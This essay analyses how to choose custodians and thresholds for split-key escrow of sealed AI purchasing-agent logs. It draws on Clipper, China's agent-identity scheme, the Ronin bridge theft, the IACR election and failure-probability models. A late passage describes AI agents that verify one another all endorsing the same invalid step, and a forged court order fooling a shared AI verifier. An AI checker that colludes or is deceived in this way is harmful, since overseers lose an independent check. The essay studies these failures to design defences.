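Both conditions must hold for every name in the register. Adding them gives 2r ≤ n − 1, so no threshold works if any controller can reach half or more of the custodians. If the largest count, r, is below half, every threshold from r + 1 to n − r passes.

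Some controllers can stop a custodian but can't make it decrypt anything. Cloud company W, for example, could switch off the machines it rents to the manufacturer and the supplier, but it can't use their shares if each share is stored in tamper-resistant hardware that only its custodian can activate. For a controller like W, only the condition against blocking matters.

### Country A fails at every threshold

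With a threshold of four out of six custodians, a controller that reaches four can open records alone, and one that reaches three can block their opening. State A reaches four, so it could order those custodians to open every record the purchasing agent ever produced, or to refuse to open records when the supplier sues.

Changing the threshold only changes the way in which the arrangement fails:

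| Threshold out of six | Country A alone (four custodians) | Country B alone (two custodians) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Can open | Can open |
| 3 or 4 | Can open and block | Can do neither |
| 5 or 6 | Can block | Can block |

A threshold of five of six takes away A's power to open records alone, but it gives each state a veto. If A sides with its own manufacturer, the supplier can't get the log of a disputed order.

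The companies therefore have to replace some of A's custodians, and it matters where the replacements are. Keeping the threshold at four of six, and calling a third country C, the possibilities are:

| Change | Custodians in A, B and C | What one state can still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 0 | A can open and block |
| Replace one regulator with a custodian in C | 3, 2, 1 | A can block |
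| Replace both regulators with custodians in B | 2, 4, 0 | B can open and block |
| Replace one regulator with a custodian in B and one with a custodian in C | 2, 3, 1 | B can block |
| Replace both regulators with custodians in C | 2, 2, 2 | Nothing |

One replacement in C stops A from opening records alone, but it takes two to also stop A from blocking others from opening them. The two replacements could also be in different third countries.

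The two regulators are probably the right custodians to replace, since both are likely to stay out of a private dispute. Without them, however, no custodian has a duty to protect the employees and rival suppliers whose data is in the log. If the replacements are, say, a notary and an arbitration institute in C, the agreement could require the notary to raise those parties' interests before it supplies a partial decryption. Companies that want to keep the regulators could instead add a condition on groups to the count. They could also keep all six custodians and add three in third countries, with five of the nine needed to open a record. A's four custodians would then meet both limits exactly.

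Vendor V needs the same treatment. If the six custodians were split between two vendors, three each, a faulty update from either vendor could keep the records shut. With three vendors and two custodians each, no single vendor could open the records or keep them shut.

### Clipper's two agencies and one President

The United States government tried a split key on a national scale with the Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, which encrypted telephone calls but let investigators with a wiretap decrypt them. Denning and Smid describe the arrangement in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994). Smid managed the programme and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. The government split each chip's unique key into two random-looking components and gave one to each of two "escrow agents": the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury.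 Decrypting a call required both components, a 2-of-2 rule.

The government took precautions against rogue officials. Officers from both agencies had to attend when a contractor programmed the chips. To get a key, an investigator had to give both agencies the chip's identifier and certify that the wiretap was legal. The officers who supplied the key components weren't allowed to operate the device that decrypted calls, and the system kept extensive audit records.

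None of this restrained the President. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by the US scientific academies' research arm, pointed out that everyone in the executive branch answers to the President, so corruption at the highest level could spread to both agencies. It noted that past White Houses had tried to use the tax authority to harass political enemies. The Treasury, one of the two agents, also had law-enforcement duties and could conduct some wiretaps, so it might have had to judge its own requests.

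The President's count was two, which exceeded the limit of t − 1 = 1. The limit for blocking was n − t = 0, which no controller can meet because each custodian has a veto under any 2-of-2 rule.

The National Research Council considered moving the keys to the courts, which already approve wiretaps, but noted that judges would then have to rule on alleged misuse of keys by their own branch. It also discussed wider splits, such as three of five. Its best argument for government agents was that voters can replace a government that misbehaves, but this would do little to reassure the supplier in B, who has no vote in A.

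The sources give no example of the two agencies colluding. When Denning and Smid wrote, the agencies had not yet released any operational key components. Clipper shows how hard it is to get people to trust custodians who share a superior. The National Research Council lists mistrust of government agents among the main criticisms of the scheme. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T was the only company to build a full product on it. The government had abandoned it by 1998.

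Country A's public bodies may be more independent of one another than two departments under one President. In a country with strong courts, a minister can't give orders to a court registry, and the law often protects a data-protection authority from instructions, so the count for A's government alone might be only one or two. But A's parliament can change the law, and six years is longer than most parliaments last. It is safer to use the larger count, which covers everything the state of A could lawfully do.

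### China's split between two agencies

A Chinese system for identifying AI agents uses the same 2-of-2 structure, with data instead of keys. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes a national service, due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, that links each agent to a verified person or company. Businesses that deal with the agent can confirm that the link exists but can't see who is behind it.

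Two agencies hold the information needed to find out:

- The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows which reference number belongs to which person.
- The State Information Center, a public institution under the state's economic planning agency, knows which reference number belongs to which agent.

An authority that wants to trace an agent first orders the Center to hand over the reference number and then orders the ministry to look it up. When a company is behind the agent, a body under the national market regulator takes the ministry's place.

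With this split, a thief or a curious official at either agency gets only half of the information, whereas a single database would expose all of it. But He and colleagues say that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies. The state can therefore compel two out of two custodians, as the President could under Clipper. No technical control would block an improper order, and the system doesn't notify the person whom the authority identifies.

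He and colleagues argue that an institutional split at least makes compulsion visible, because two orders to two agencies leave two paper trails. Those trails might help a later inquiry, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to check a whole trace, and both logs belong to agencies of the state that gave the orders. The paper predates the launch and reports no measurements. Its first author runs a company that owns part of the venture operating the system, and the other authors work for institutions involved in it. These ties are a reason to discount their praise of the design and give more weight to their admissions.

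They also propose a method for choosing among designs, based on the proportionality test that courts use to decide whether an intrusion on someone's rights goes further than its purpose requires. They compare three arrangements: people hold their own credentials and decide what to disclose, the state holds identities in escrow, or k of n parties must cooperate cryptographically to reveal an identity. The choice depends mainly on whether the people concerned have more reason to fear companies or the state. State escrow is the default if they have more reason to fear companies, because it keeps identities away from companies; otherwise they should hold their own credentials. The legal seriousness of what the agents do and the quality of the rule of law can change the default. Where courts can't credibly restrain the authority, He and colleagues advise against escrow altogether.

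The method gives no clear answer in the purchasing case because the two companies fear different things. The manufacturer mainly fears that the supplier will read its price ceilings, while the supplier has reason to fear country A, which might favour its own manufacturer. A threshold spread over several states guards against both, and He and colleagues accept that a threshold resists abuse better than their own design. They object that a quorum can be hard to assemble and that a state would in practice appoint its members anyway. A quorum could also be hard to assemble in the steel dispute, but two companies writing a contract can appoint custodians that no single state controls.

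### Ronin, where one forgotten permission was enough

The theft from the Ronin bridge shows that a small change can turn a passing count into a failing one. Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity, and its bridge held money that players had moved from Ethereum, another blockchain. Ronin's *Community Alert*, published after the theft, says that five of nine "validators" had to sign a withdrawal to approve it. The same arithmetic applies to custodians who decrypt records, although the validators were signing payments.

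Sky Mavis ran four of the nine. With n = 9 and t = 5, both limits are four, so the company met both conditions but was at each limit.

In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users and asked for help from Axie DAO, an organisation that was associated with the game and ran its own validator. Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf. Most of this access ended the following month, but some remained, according to ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency*. A register of owners would still have shown four validators for Sky Mavis and one for Axie DAO, even though Sky Mavis could make all five sign.

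The attacker got into Sky Mavis's systems by phishing one employee, as ForkLog reported, then took control of the company's four validators and used the leftover permission to get the fifth signature. On 23 March 2022 the attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) put the total at about 600 million dollars. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't.

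Sky Mavis hadn't tried to cheat anyone, but a high count is dangerous even when the controller is honest, because a thief who breaks into the controller gets everything the controller can reach. The case is also a reason to leave some slack and to repeat the count whenever a custodian changes a supplier, merges or gives another custodian temporary access. Under the revised arrangement, with two custodians in each of three countries and a threshold of four, one overlooked link would give some state three custodians. That state could block the opening of a record but couldn't open one itself. With a threshold of three, the same mistake would let it open everything. Four is the better choice because nobody can undo an improper opening.

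After the theft, Sky Mavis said it would require eight of nine signatures, Fortune (2022) reported. This makes theft much harder, but it lets any two validators stop all withdrawals, and Sky Mavis could do so alone while it ran two or more. That trade-off may be sensible for a vault of money, but records that a supplier needs in court could far too easily stay sealed. The Block also reported a plan to expand to 100 validators, which would help only if Sky Mavis couldn't reach most of the new ones.

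### Orders that cross borders

Moving two shares to country C lowers A's count only if A can't compel the custodians there. A state can order whoever stores a share to hand over a copy, or order the custodian to produce a partial decryption. Which of these orders works abroad depends on the custodian's business ties and on the treaties between the two countries.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. It also lets the US government make agreements that allow foreign authorities to send orders directly to American providers. British authorities have been able to do this since 2022. If the notary in C and the trustee in B both stored their shares with an American cloud company, the United States would have a count of two, even though no custodian is there.

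Encryption limits this reach because the Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt what they store. A share that a provider holds only in encrypted form is useless to an investigator. Keeping shares in hardware on the custodian's premises avoids the problem.

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, creates a similar power among member states. A judge in one state can order a service provider in another to produce the content of stored data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. For such an order, the crime under investigation must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, and authorities in the provider's state can object on limited grounds. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to 2 percent of their worldwide turnover. The Regulation covers cloud storage but not a notary who keeps a share in a safe,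 and it doesn't oblige providers to decrypt data.

Most member states use the European Investigation Order for evidence that other people hold. It gives the receiving state 30 days to recognise a request and another 90 to carry it out. If A and C are both in the EU, A's prosecutors could plausibly reach the custodians in C within months. It would be prudent to count the two countries as one for criminal investigations, which would make the total four. The companies would then need to find a custodian further away.

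Elsewhere, the usual route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence through its courts. The process is slow; a review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The second court matters more for secrecy than the delay does, because it applies its own law and can refuse the request.

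National secrecy laws can strengthen that refusal. A French statute of 1968 forbids people to hand over commercial information for use in foreign proceedings except through treaty channels. China's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. But such laws protect a custodian only if it has no staff or assets that another country could penalise. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that the French statute did not prevent American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence. A custodian with offices in both countries may be penalised whichever order it obeys, and will probably disobey the order that carries the lighter penalty. The register should therefore list each custodian's home state and every other country where it has staff or assets.

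With real foreign custodians, A can open a record improperly only if it gets at least two custodians outside its borders to act, either through foreign courts or by pressuring them directly. The same barrier slows legitimate openings. In the steel dispute, if the manufacturer refuses, the registry, the supplier and the trustee provide three partial decryptions, and the fourth has to come from C. A company suing over an unpaid invoice cannot use the criminal-law powers above. A court in A or B could send a letter of request under the Hague Evidence Convention, which covers civil cases, but this can also take months, and the custodians in C cannot speed it up.

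The custodians in C could agree in advance to act within 30 days of a decision by a named arbitration panel, without waiting for a local court. This would avoid most of the delay, though a lawyer in C would have to check that local secrecy law allows it. The agreement must be limited to disputes between the two companies, because if it covered "any competent authority", A could use it to get around the courts of C.

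### How much of the case against key escrow survives

Many cryptographers would object to the whole arrangement, wherever the custodians are. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) and *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Hal Abelson and colleagues, including several of the field's founders, argued against systems that keep a way into encrypted data for the authorities. One of those colleagues was Matt Blaze, who found a way around the Clipper chip's escrow mechanism in 1994. The group's main argument is that nobody knows how to build a way in that works only for people with good reasons. They warned that the keys would attract thieves and spies who want the data, that the extra machinery would introduce flaws, and that once one government had access, others would demand it.

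He and his colleagues say that their design's two-agency split fully answers the worry about a concentrated target, because there is no single database to steal. They claim only that the design weakens the complexity argument, and they concede that it does not answer the argument about precedent.

For sealed agent records, the argument that an attacker would have to compromise several targets holds only if few custodians are under common control. In the revised arrangement, an attacker has to compromise four organisations in at least two countries, running software from at least two vendors. If state A could still compel four custodians, a spy would need only to infiltrate the office that gives them orders. The National Research Council also cautions that spreading a fixed security budget over many custodians may leave each of them less secure. Splitting the key also does not protect the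 plaintext once a combiner has it.

The complexity argument applies more strongly to a threshold scheme than to the Chinese design. That design, by He and colleagues, avoids new cryptography by relying on two ordinary databases, while the purchasing case needs joint key generation and six sets of specialised hardware that must work for six years. But some of the complexity that worried critics in the 1990s came from demands that don't arise here. Clipper's designers wanted investigators to be able to decrypt calls within two hours of certifying their authority, and the FBI wanted escrow agents to keep requests secret. The custodians of the purchasing records can take days or weeks and tell both companies about every request, which leaves time to notice a suspicious one.

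The comparison also depends on what would happen without a split key. The manufacturer alone would then control the key to its log. That arrangement is also a concentrated target, and the supplier can't get evidence from it. The split looks like an improvement on this, provided that the manufacturer doesn't keep an unprotected copy of the log alongside the sealed one. Critics of escrow usually compare it instead with encryption that no outsider can open, and by that standard any escrow makes people less safe.

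Once custodians can open the records, a legislature can order them to do so for new purposes, and no choice of threshold prevents that. It can also dictate who the custodians are. According to the National Research Council, the FBI said in 1995 that escrow agents for domestic products should operate in the United States and should not be foreign companies or governments. If country A adopted such a rule for its manufacturers' records, the shares in B and C would have to move to A, which would then hold six.

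## Calculating the threshold

The test for common control rules out some thresholds but can leave more than one to choose from. In the revised arrangement, where a notary and an arbitration institute in country C replace A's two regulators, thresholds of three and four both pass as long as no controller reaches more than two custodians. To choose between them, the companies have to estimate how likely each kind of failure is and how much harm it would do.

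### From six custodians to two failure rates

Let p be the chance that a given custodian's share becomes available for an improper opening at some point in the six years, including through theft, bribery or coercion. Let q be the chance that a custodian cannot or will not act when properly asked. Suppose for now that p and q are the same for all six custodians, and that the custodians are independent, so that one's failure makes another's no more likely.

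Take a threshold of four. The chance that four particular custodians join an improper opening and the other two don't is p⁴(1 − p)². There are 15 ways to choose four custodians out of six, so the chance that exactly four join is 15p⁴(1 − p)². Adding the chances for exactly five and exactly six gives the total. For any threshold t and any number of custodians n, the formula is

improper(t) = Σ (n choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from t to n,

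where "n choose i" is the number of ways to pick i custodians out of n.

A failed opening needs a blocking group, which has at least n − t + 1 members, so

failed(t) = Σ (n choose j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from n − t + 1 to n.

*Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes the security of shared wallets by the same two counts, one for leaked keys and one for lost keys. The formulas turn these counts into probabilities. With p at 5 percent and q at 10 percent, which are illustrative values, the results for six custodians are:

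| Threshold out of six | Improper opening | Failed opening |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3% | 0.0055% |
| 3 | 0.22% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.0086% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.00018% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.0000016% | 47% |

Raising the threshold from three to four makes an improper opening about 26 times less likely, but makes a proper request about 12 times more likely to fail. If all six custodians are required, almost half of proper requests fail, even though each custodian is 90 percent reliable.

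### The IACR election of 2025

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the main academic conferences in cryptography, had trouble with such a rule in its 2025 election. Its members elect officers through Helios, an online voting system that adds up encrypted votes so that only the total needs decrypting. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decryption required all three.

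One trustee lost his part of the key. IACR (2025) announced on 21 November that the loss was irretrievable and called it "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could read the result, so the election committee declared the vote void and scheduled a new one to run until 20 December.

The committee had required all three trustees so that no two of them could collude. heise online's *WTF*, a news report on the case, remarked that the committee apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. With the same illustrative p and q, a three-of-three rule has a 0.0125 percent chance of an improper opening and a 27 percent chance of a failed one. The real q was presumably lower, because the trustees only had to keep their keys for the length of an election. But an election result always has to be opened, whereas the manufacturer's log may never need to be.

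The IACR announced that it would switch to two of three and give trustees written instructions for handling their keys. Under the illustrative figures, this cuts the chance of a failed opening from 27 to 2.8 percent but raises the chance of an improper one to 0.73 percent, a 58-fold increase. Any two trustees can then decrypt without the third, which the original rule was meant to prevent, as readers noted in the comments under Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025).

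One of those readers proposed three of five instead. Collusion would still take three people, but the election would survive two lost keys. The formulas give a 0.12 percent chance of an improper opening and a 0.86 percent chance of a failed one. Three of five is therefore better than two of three on both measures, if the association can find two more trustees as careful and honest as the first three.

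The software may also have limited the choice. In *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode about the election, the hosts said Helios has no built-in t-of-n mode. Their guest, who works on voting systems, was fairly sure other developers had added one in their own versions.

### Weighing the two failures

The table of failure rates can't pick a threshold by itself, because an improper opening and a failed one do different amounts of damage. Let C be the cost of an improper opening, L the cost of a failed one, and d the chance that anyone ever properly needs the record. (If several disputes are likely, d is their expected number.) The expected loss at threshold t is then

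C × improper(t) + d × L × failed(t).

Raising the threshold from t to t + 1 makes a difference in only two situations. It prevents an improper opening when exactly t custodians would have joined in, and it causes a failed one when exactly n − t custodians are missing. There are as many ways to choose t custodians as to choose the n − t left over, so these numbers cancel when the two chances are compared. The higher threshold is better when

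C/(dL) > ((1 − q)/p)ᵗ × (q/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻ᵗ.

With p at 5 percent and q at 10 percent, (1 − q)/p is 18 and q/(1 − p) is about 0.105. For the step from three to four, the right-hand side is 18³ × 0.105³, or about 6.8. Every further step multiplies it by 171, which gives wide ranges:

| C/(dL) | Threshold with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0002 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.0002 to 0.04 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.04 to 6.8 | 3 of 6 |
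| 6.8 to 1,160 | 4 of 6 |
| 1,160 to 199,000 | 5 of 6 |
| Above 199,000 | 6 of 6 |

Because the ranges are so wide, the companies need only a rough idea of the costs. Suppose a leak of the manufacturer's price ceilings would cost 880,000 euros, the figure used earlier for choosing a trustee, and a supplier who can't get the log would lose a claim worth 400,000 euros. If the chance of such a dispute in six years is 10 percent, dL is 40,000 euros and C/(dL) is 22, well inside the range for four of six. The expected loss is about 710 euros with a threshold of four, 2,010 with three and 4,570 with five. With these costs, four is the best choice for any chance of a dispute between 0.2 and 32 percent.

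The two companies won't agree on the ratio, however. The manufacturer bears most of C. In the steel dispute the supplier bears L, so it would prefer a lower threshold. In a dispute where the manufacturer needs the log, that company bears L as well. Before any dispute, the natural compromise is to minimise the two companies' combined losses, as the example does.

In *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, Ray and Saraswathi (2025) study the same problem for someone who guards bitcoin with several keys. They choose the threshold that minimises the expected loss from theft plus the expected loss from being locked out. Their model uses a single value for both losses, which makes sense for money because the owner loses it either way. For a sealed record, the two losses need separate estimates, because a log that the supplier has read improperly is still available to a court.

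The companies should compare actual numbers of custodians and not just the fraction m/n, because thresholds with the same fraction can carry very different risks. Under the binomial formulas, two of three has a 0.73 percent chance of an improper opening and a 2.8 percent chance of a failed one, while four of six has chances of 0.0086 percent and 1.6 percent. Ray and Saraswathi describe a threshold by its fraction and assume that two of three and four of six are equivalent, leaving the differences to later research.

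### Where p and q could come from

Nobody has good statistics on how often a notary or a court registry betrays or loses a key share. The 5 percent figure for p has a precedent in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. A signing key protects the DNS root, and several people with separate roles must take part in a ceremony to use it. Internet Society's *Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC)* (2015) quotes a blog post by Ólafur Guðmundsson, who writes that the roles keep the chance of a successful conspiracy below one in a million, "assuming a 5% dishonesty rate".

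That is a planning assumption, not a measurement, but it shows how demanding a target of one in a million is. If each person has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance that four particular people are all dishonest is about 1 in 160,000, and for five it is about 1 in 3.2 million. With six custodians, a threshold of four gives an 86 in a million chance of an improper opening, and even a threshold of five slightly misses the target. A steel buyer's price ceilings can have a less strict target than the root key, which protects much of the internet.

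The rate at which people lose their own keys is a rough guide to q. *Phoenix* (2021), a paper on protecting cryptocurrency wallets, cites a 2019 estimate that a fifth of all mined bitcoin was lost. Spread evenly over Bitcoin's first ten years, that is about 2 percent a year, or 12 percent over six years. This conversion is crude because the share of coins lost isn't the share of keys lost, many coins were less than ten years old, and early owners had little reason to look after coins that were worth almost nothing. A notary under contract to keep a key should lose it less often than those owners did.

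Failure rates are better documented for hardware. Ordinary servers fail at a rate of about 4 percent a year, according to *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025), a paper on consensus protocols, which keep a group of computers in agreement about shared data even if some fail. A custodian that kept its share on one such server, without a backup or a replacement, would have a 22 percent chance of losing it within six years. Annual rates always need to be converted to the full period in this way. The conversion also works in reverse, so a p of 5 percent over six years corresponds to about 0.85 percent a year.

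Frank and colleagues argue that designers should give each machine its own failure probability instead of assuming a fixed maximum number of faults. They suggest doing the same for trust, giving a long-standing contractual partner a low probability and members from an enemy state a high one. The probabilities would also change over time, as hardware ages or relations between countries worsen. In the purchasing case, a supplier that no longer needs the manufacturer's business would get a higher failure probability than when it signed the contract.

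The custodians can also collect their own data. The DNS root key again offers a model. ICANN, which manages the key, holds ceremonies four times a year, and at least three of 21 volunteers from the internet community attend each one, according to its *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014). If the six custodians held a test opening every quarter, they would have 24 results a year. A year without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that q was below about 12 percent. However, the tests would show only that the custodians are able to act, because a custodian that takes part in every test may still refuse in a real dispute.

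With data this poor, it matters more how far the answer moves when p and q are wrong:

| p | q | Improper opening at 4 of 6 | Failed opening at 4 of 6 | C/(dL) for which 4 of 6 is best | Best threshold if C/(dL) is 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.000015% | 1.6% | 751 to 669,000 | 3 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0086% | 0.22% | 1 to 361 | 4 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.0086% | 1.6% | 6.8 to 1,160 | 4 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.0086% | 9.9% | 38 to 2,900 | 3 |
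| 10% | 10% | 0.13% | 1.6% | 1 to 81 | 4 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.18 to 6.4 | 5 |

The failure rates are much more sensitive to p and q than the best threshold is. Doubling p from 5 to 10 percent makes an improper opening 15 times more likely, because four custodians have to go wrong together. Doubling q from 10 to 20 percent makes a failed opening six times more likely. The best threshold changes by at most one in these examples.

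One row contradicts Ray and Saraswathi, who conclude that better security justifies a higher threshold. Here, cutting p from 5 to 1 percent lowers the best threshold from four to three. In their model, better security makes the chance of theft fall more steeply as the threshold rises, so an extra key adds more protection. In the binomial model, a low p leaves so little risk at three of six that requiring a fourth custodian removes hardly any more. The binomial model seems to fit custodians better because it starts from what each of them might do. In both models, more reliable key holders, with a lower q, justify a higher threshold.

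Ray and Saraswathi also let the probabilities change over time. As owners lose keys over the years, the best threshold usually falls, unless attackers gain access much faster than owners lose it. The best threshold for the purchasing records could also fall, because by year five a leak of old price ceilings might cost only 220,000 euros. That would lower C/(dL) to 5.5, just below the range for four of six. Bitcoin can enforce a scheduled change with a time lock, but the custodians would have to meet again, create new shares for a threshold of three and destroy the old ones. The gain looks too small to justify another setup session.

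### When one company refuses

So far, all six custodians have had the same q. That may be reasonable when the companies sign the contract, but not when the supplier asks for the log. In the steel dispute, the supplier's q is 0 and the manufacturer's is 100 percent, so the outcome depends on the four neutral custodians. If each of them still has a 10 percent chance of not acting, an opening that requires four of the six custodians fails 5.2 percent of the time, more than three times the 1.6 percent in the first table.

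| Threshold out of six | Neutral custodians the supplier needs | Failed opening if the manufacturer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.37% |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 34% |
| 6 | Cannot open | 100% |

This weakens the case for a threshold of four. With the same costs, the expected loss is now about 2,170 euros at four and 2,110 at three, so the two are practically tied.

The neutral custodians' reliability matters more than whether the threshold is three or four. If they were as unresponsive as the US court clerks in Court Watch's informal test, half of whom never replied, an attempt to unseal the records with a threshold of four of six would fail 69 percent of the time. If a binding deadline cut their q to 5 percent, it would fail 1.4 percent of the time, and four would again be clearly better than three.

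Custodians can also differ in p, and then a plain count may not be the best rule. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) presents an algorithm that searches for a nearly optimal rule, given each credential's chances of loss, leakage and theft. In one example, a cryptocurrency owner has several ordinary keys and a few that are easy to lose but cannot leak, and the best rule accepts any one of the easily lost keys or a majority of the ordinary ones. Frank and colleagues report something similar for a cluster of seven servers. Replacing three of them with much more reliable machines raised the cluster's safety only from 99.88 to 99.98 percent, because the protocol might still store data on the unreliable ones alone. Requiring every quorum to include a reliable machine would raise durability to 99.994 percent. The equivalent rule for custodians would require every group that can unseal the records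 to include a reliable custodian.

### When custodians fail together

The assumption of independence does more to flatter the results than any particular value of p or q. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes this point about a model of his own. It concerns rollups, systems that process transactions outside the main blockchain and rely on a proof system to show that the results are correct. Because the proof system may have bugs, a security council can overrule it. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, compares three levels of council power:

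- At stage 0, four of seven members can overrule the proof system whenever they like.
- At stage 1, it takes six of eight, and at least three members, enough to block a decision, must come from outside the main organisation.
- At stage 2, the council can act only when there is a provable bug.

Each member has an independent 10 percent chance of being "broken". A broken member both signs things it shouldn't and fails to sign things it should, so p and q are both 10 percent and the two failures always coincide. This simplification would fit the purchasing case poorly, because a court registry can be slow without being corrupt.

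At stage 0, the chance that four or more of the seven members are broken is 0.27 percent. At stage 1, the chance that six or more of the eight are broken, enough to force through a false result, is only 0.0023 percent. The chance that three or more are broken, enough to stop the council from correcting the proof system, is 3.8 percent. Buterin multiplies this 3.8 percent by the proof system's own chance of failure, because a blocked council does harm only if the proof system fails too. The proof system's chance of failure plays the same role as d in the purchasing case, since custodians who can't act also do no harm until somebody needs them. Buterin's formulas imply that stage 1 is safer than stage 0 when the proof system's chance of failure is below about 7 percent, and that stage 2 is safer than stage 1 when it is below about 0.0024 percent.

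He then warns that council members are not really independent and have "common mode failures", because they could collude, or someone could coerce or hack all of them in the same way. The requirement for outside members is meant to reduce this risk, but he calls it "still far from perfect". He thinks this problem strengthens the case for moving power away from councils.

Custodians can't hand their job to a proof system, so the companies have to put a number on the shared risk. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance over six years that a single event gives someone three of the six shares. It might be a flaw in a chip that three custodians use, or an overlooked link like the leftover permission at Ronin. After such an event, an attacker needs just one of the other three custodians, and the chance that at least one of them joins is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent. If the event doesn't happen, the old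 figure of 0.0086 percent still applies. At a threshold of four, the chance of an improper opening becomes

0.01 × 14.3% + 0.99 × 0.0086% ≈ 0.15%,

about 17 times what it was. The other thresholds suffer too:

| Threshold out of six | Improper opening if custodians are independent | With a 1% chance that one event captures three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.0086% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 0.00018% | 0.0074% |

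The event only slightly raises the risk that each of the three custodians it can reach will fail, from 5 percent to just under 6. If their risk rose by that much but their failures stayed independent, the chance of an improper opening with a four-of-six threshold would be 0.012 percent. Nearly all the added risk of an improper opening comes from the three custodians failing at the same time.

This also makes the smallest figures in the first table less reliable. An improper-opening rate of 0.0086 percent, or about one in 11,600, is believable only if the companies are sure that a single event capturing four custodians is far less likely than that. A one-in-a-thousand chance of such an event would add 0.1 percentage points to the rate, however honest the individual custodians were. The 0.0086 percent is best read as the lowest the risk could be, assuming the search for common control found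 everything.

A shared event can also block openings. If three custodians have a 1 percent chance of becoming unavailable at once, say because of a bad software update, the chance of a failed opening at four of six rises from 1.6 to 2.6 percent. That is a much smaller relative increase, because failed openings were already fairly common.

The shared risk also makes a threshold of four clearly better than three, when the two were nearly tied without it. If the manufacturer refuses, the four neutral custodians are at 10 percent, and there is a 1 percent chance that one event captures three shares, the expected loss is about 10,900 euros at three of six, 3,400 at four and 13,800 at five. Four is the best threshold for any C/(dL) between about 4.5 and 200. This supports the starting proposal's threshold, though for a different set of custodians. The case for four over three depends mainly on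 what one overlooked connection could do, and only a little on the honesty of individual custodians.

### Adding more custodians

If custodians are independent, adding more of them can reduce both risks. Frank and colleagues calculate that, when a majority has to work, nine servers that each fail 8 percent of the time are as dependable as three that each fail 1 percent of the time. With p at 5 percent and q at 10 percent, a threshold of five of nine custodians gives a 0.0033 percent chance of an improper opening and a 0.089 percent chance of a failed one, both lower than with four of six.

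Suppose that the three extra custodians are branches of the court registry, and that the registry's head can make all of them act. The formulas still give the same reassuring results because they count nine custodians, but there are only six decision-makers, one of whom controls four shares. The registry has a 5 percent chance of going wrong, in which case an improper opening needs only one of the other five to go wrong too, so the total chance of an improper opening is 1.1 percent. There is a 10 percent chance that the registry can't act, in which case all five of the others have to, so the total chance of a failed opening is 4.1 percent.

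| Arrangement | Improper opening | Failed opening |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6, independent | 0.0086% | 1.6% |
| 5 of 9, independent | 0.0033% | 0.089% |
| 5 of 9, with four shares under the registry's control | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Adding the branches therefore makes an improper opening about 130 times more likely than under the original four-of-six threshold, and a failed opening more than twice as likely. Shares that are always released or withheld together give one decision-maker more weight without adding another.

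Custodians can also fail together even if they have no common owner and none of them means to break the rules. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) examines this in networks of AI agents that check one another's work. Agents that follow the protocol exactly may still all endorse the same invalid step because they share data, tools or prompts, or derive from the same model. Human institutions could fail in a similar way if they delegate the checking of requests. If the notary, the trustee and the arbitration institute all used the same AI system to verify court orders, a forged order that deceived it would get three partial decryptions at once, and the supplier's own share would then be enough to open the log.

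## Requiring agreement across groups, and deciding who may veto

Under a plain count, any four of the six custodians can open records. In the original line-up, this lets the four custodians in country A open them together. So far the companies have dealt with this by replacing A's two regulators or adding custodians abroad. If they have to keep the regulators, for instance because A's law requires it, they need an access rule that also depends on which custodians agree.

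### Groups, mandatory custodians and weights

One option is to require a minimum number of approvals from each of several groups. ZKsync, a rollup, does this for emergency changes to its software. ZK Nation's *Schedule 2* requires approval from at least nine members of a security council, five "Guardians" and three signers from the ZKsync Foundation. The council had 12 members and the Guardians eight, according to an audit by OpenZeppelin (2024), so four absentees in either body could block a change. In April 2026, token holders backed a proposal by the ZKsync Security Council (2026) to shrink the council to eight members and require six approvals, which would allow three absentees on the council to block a change.

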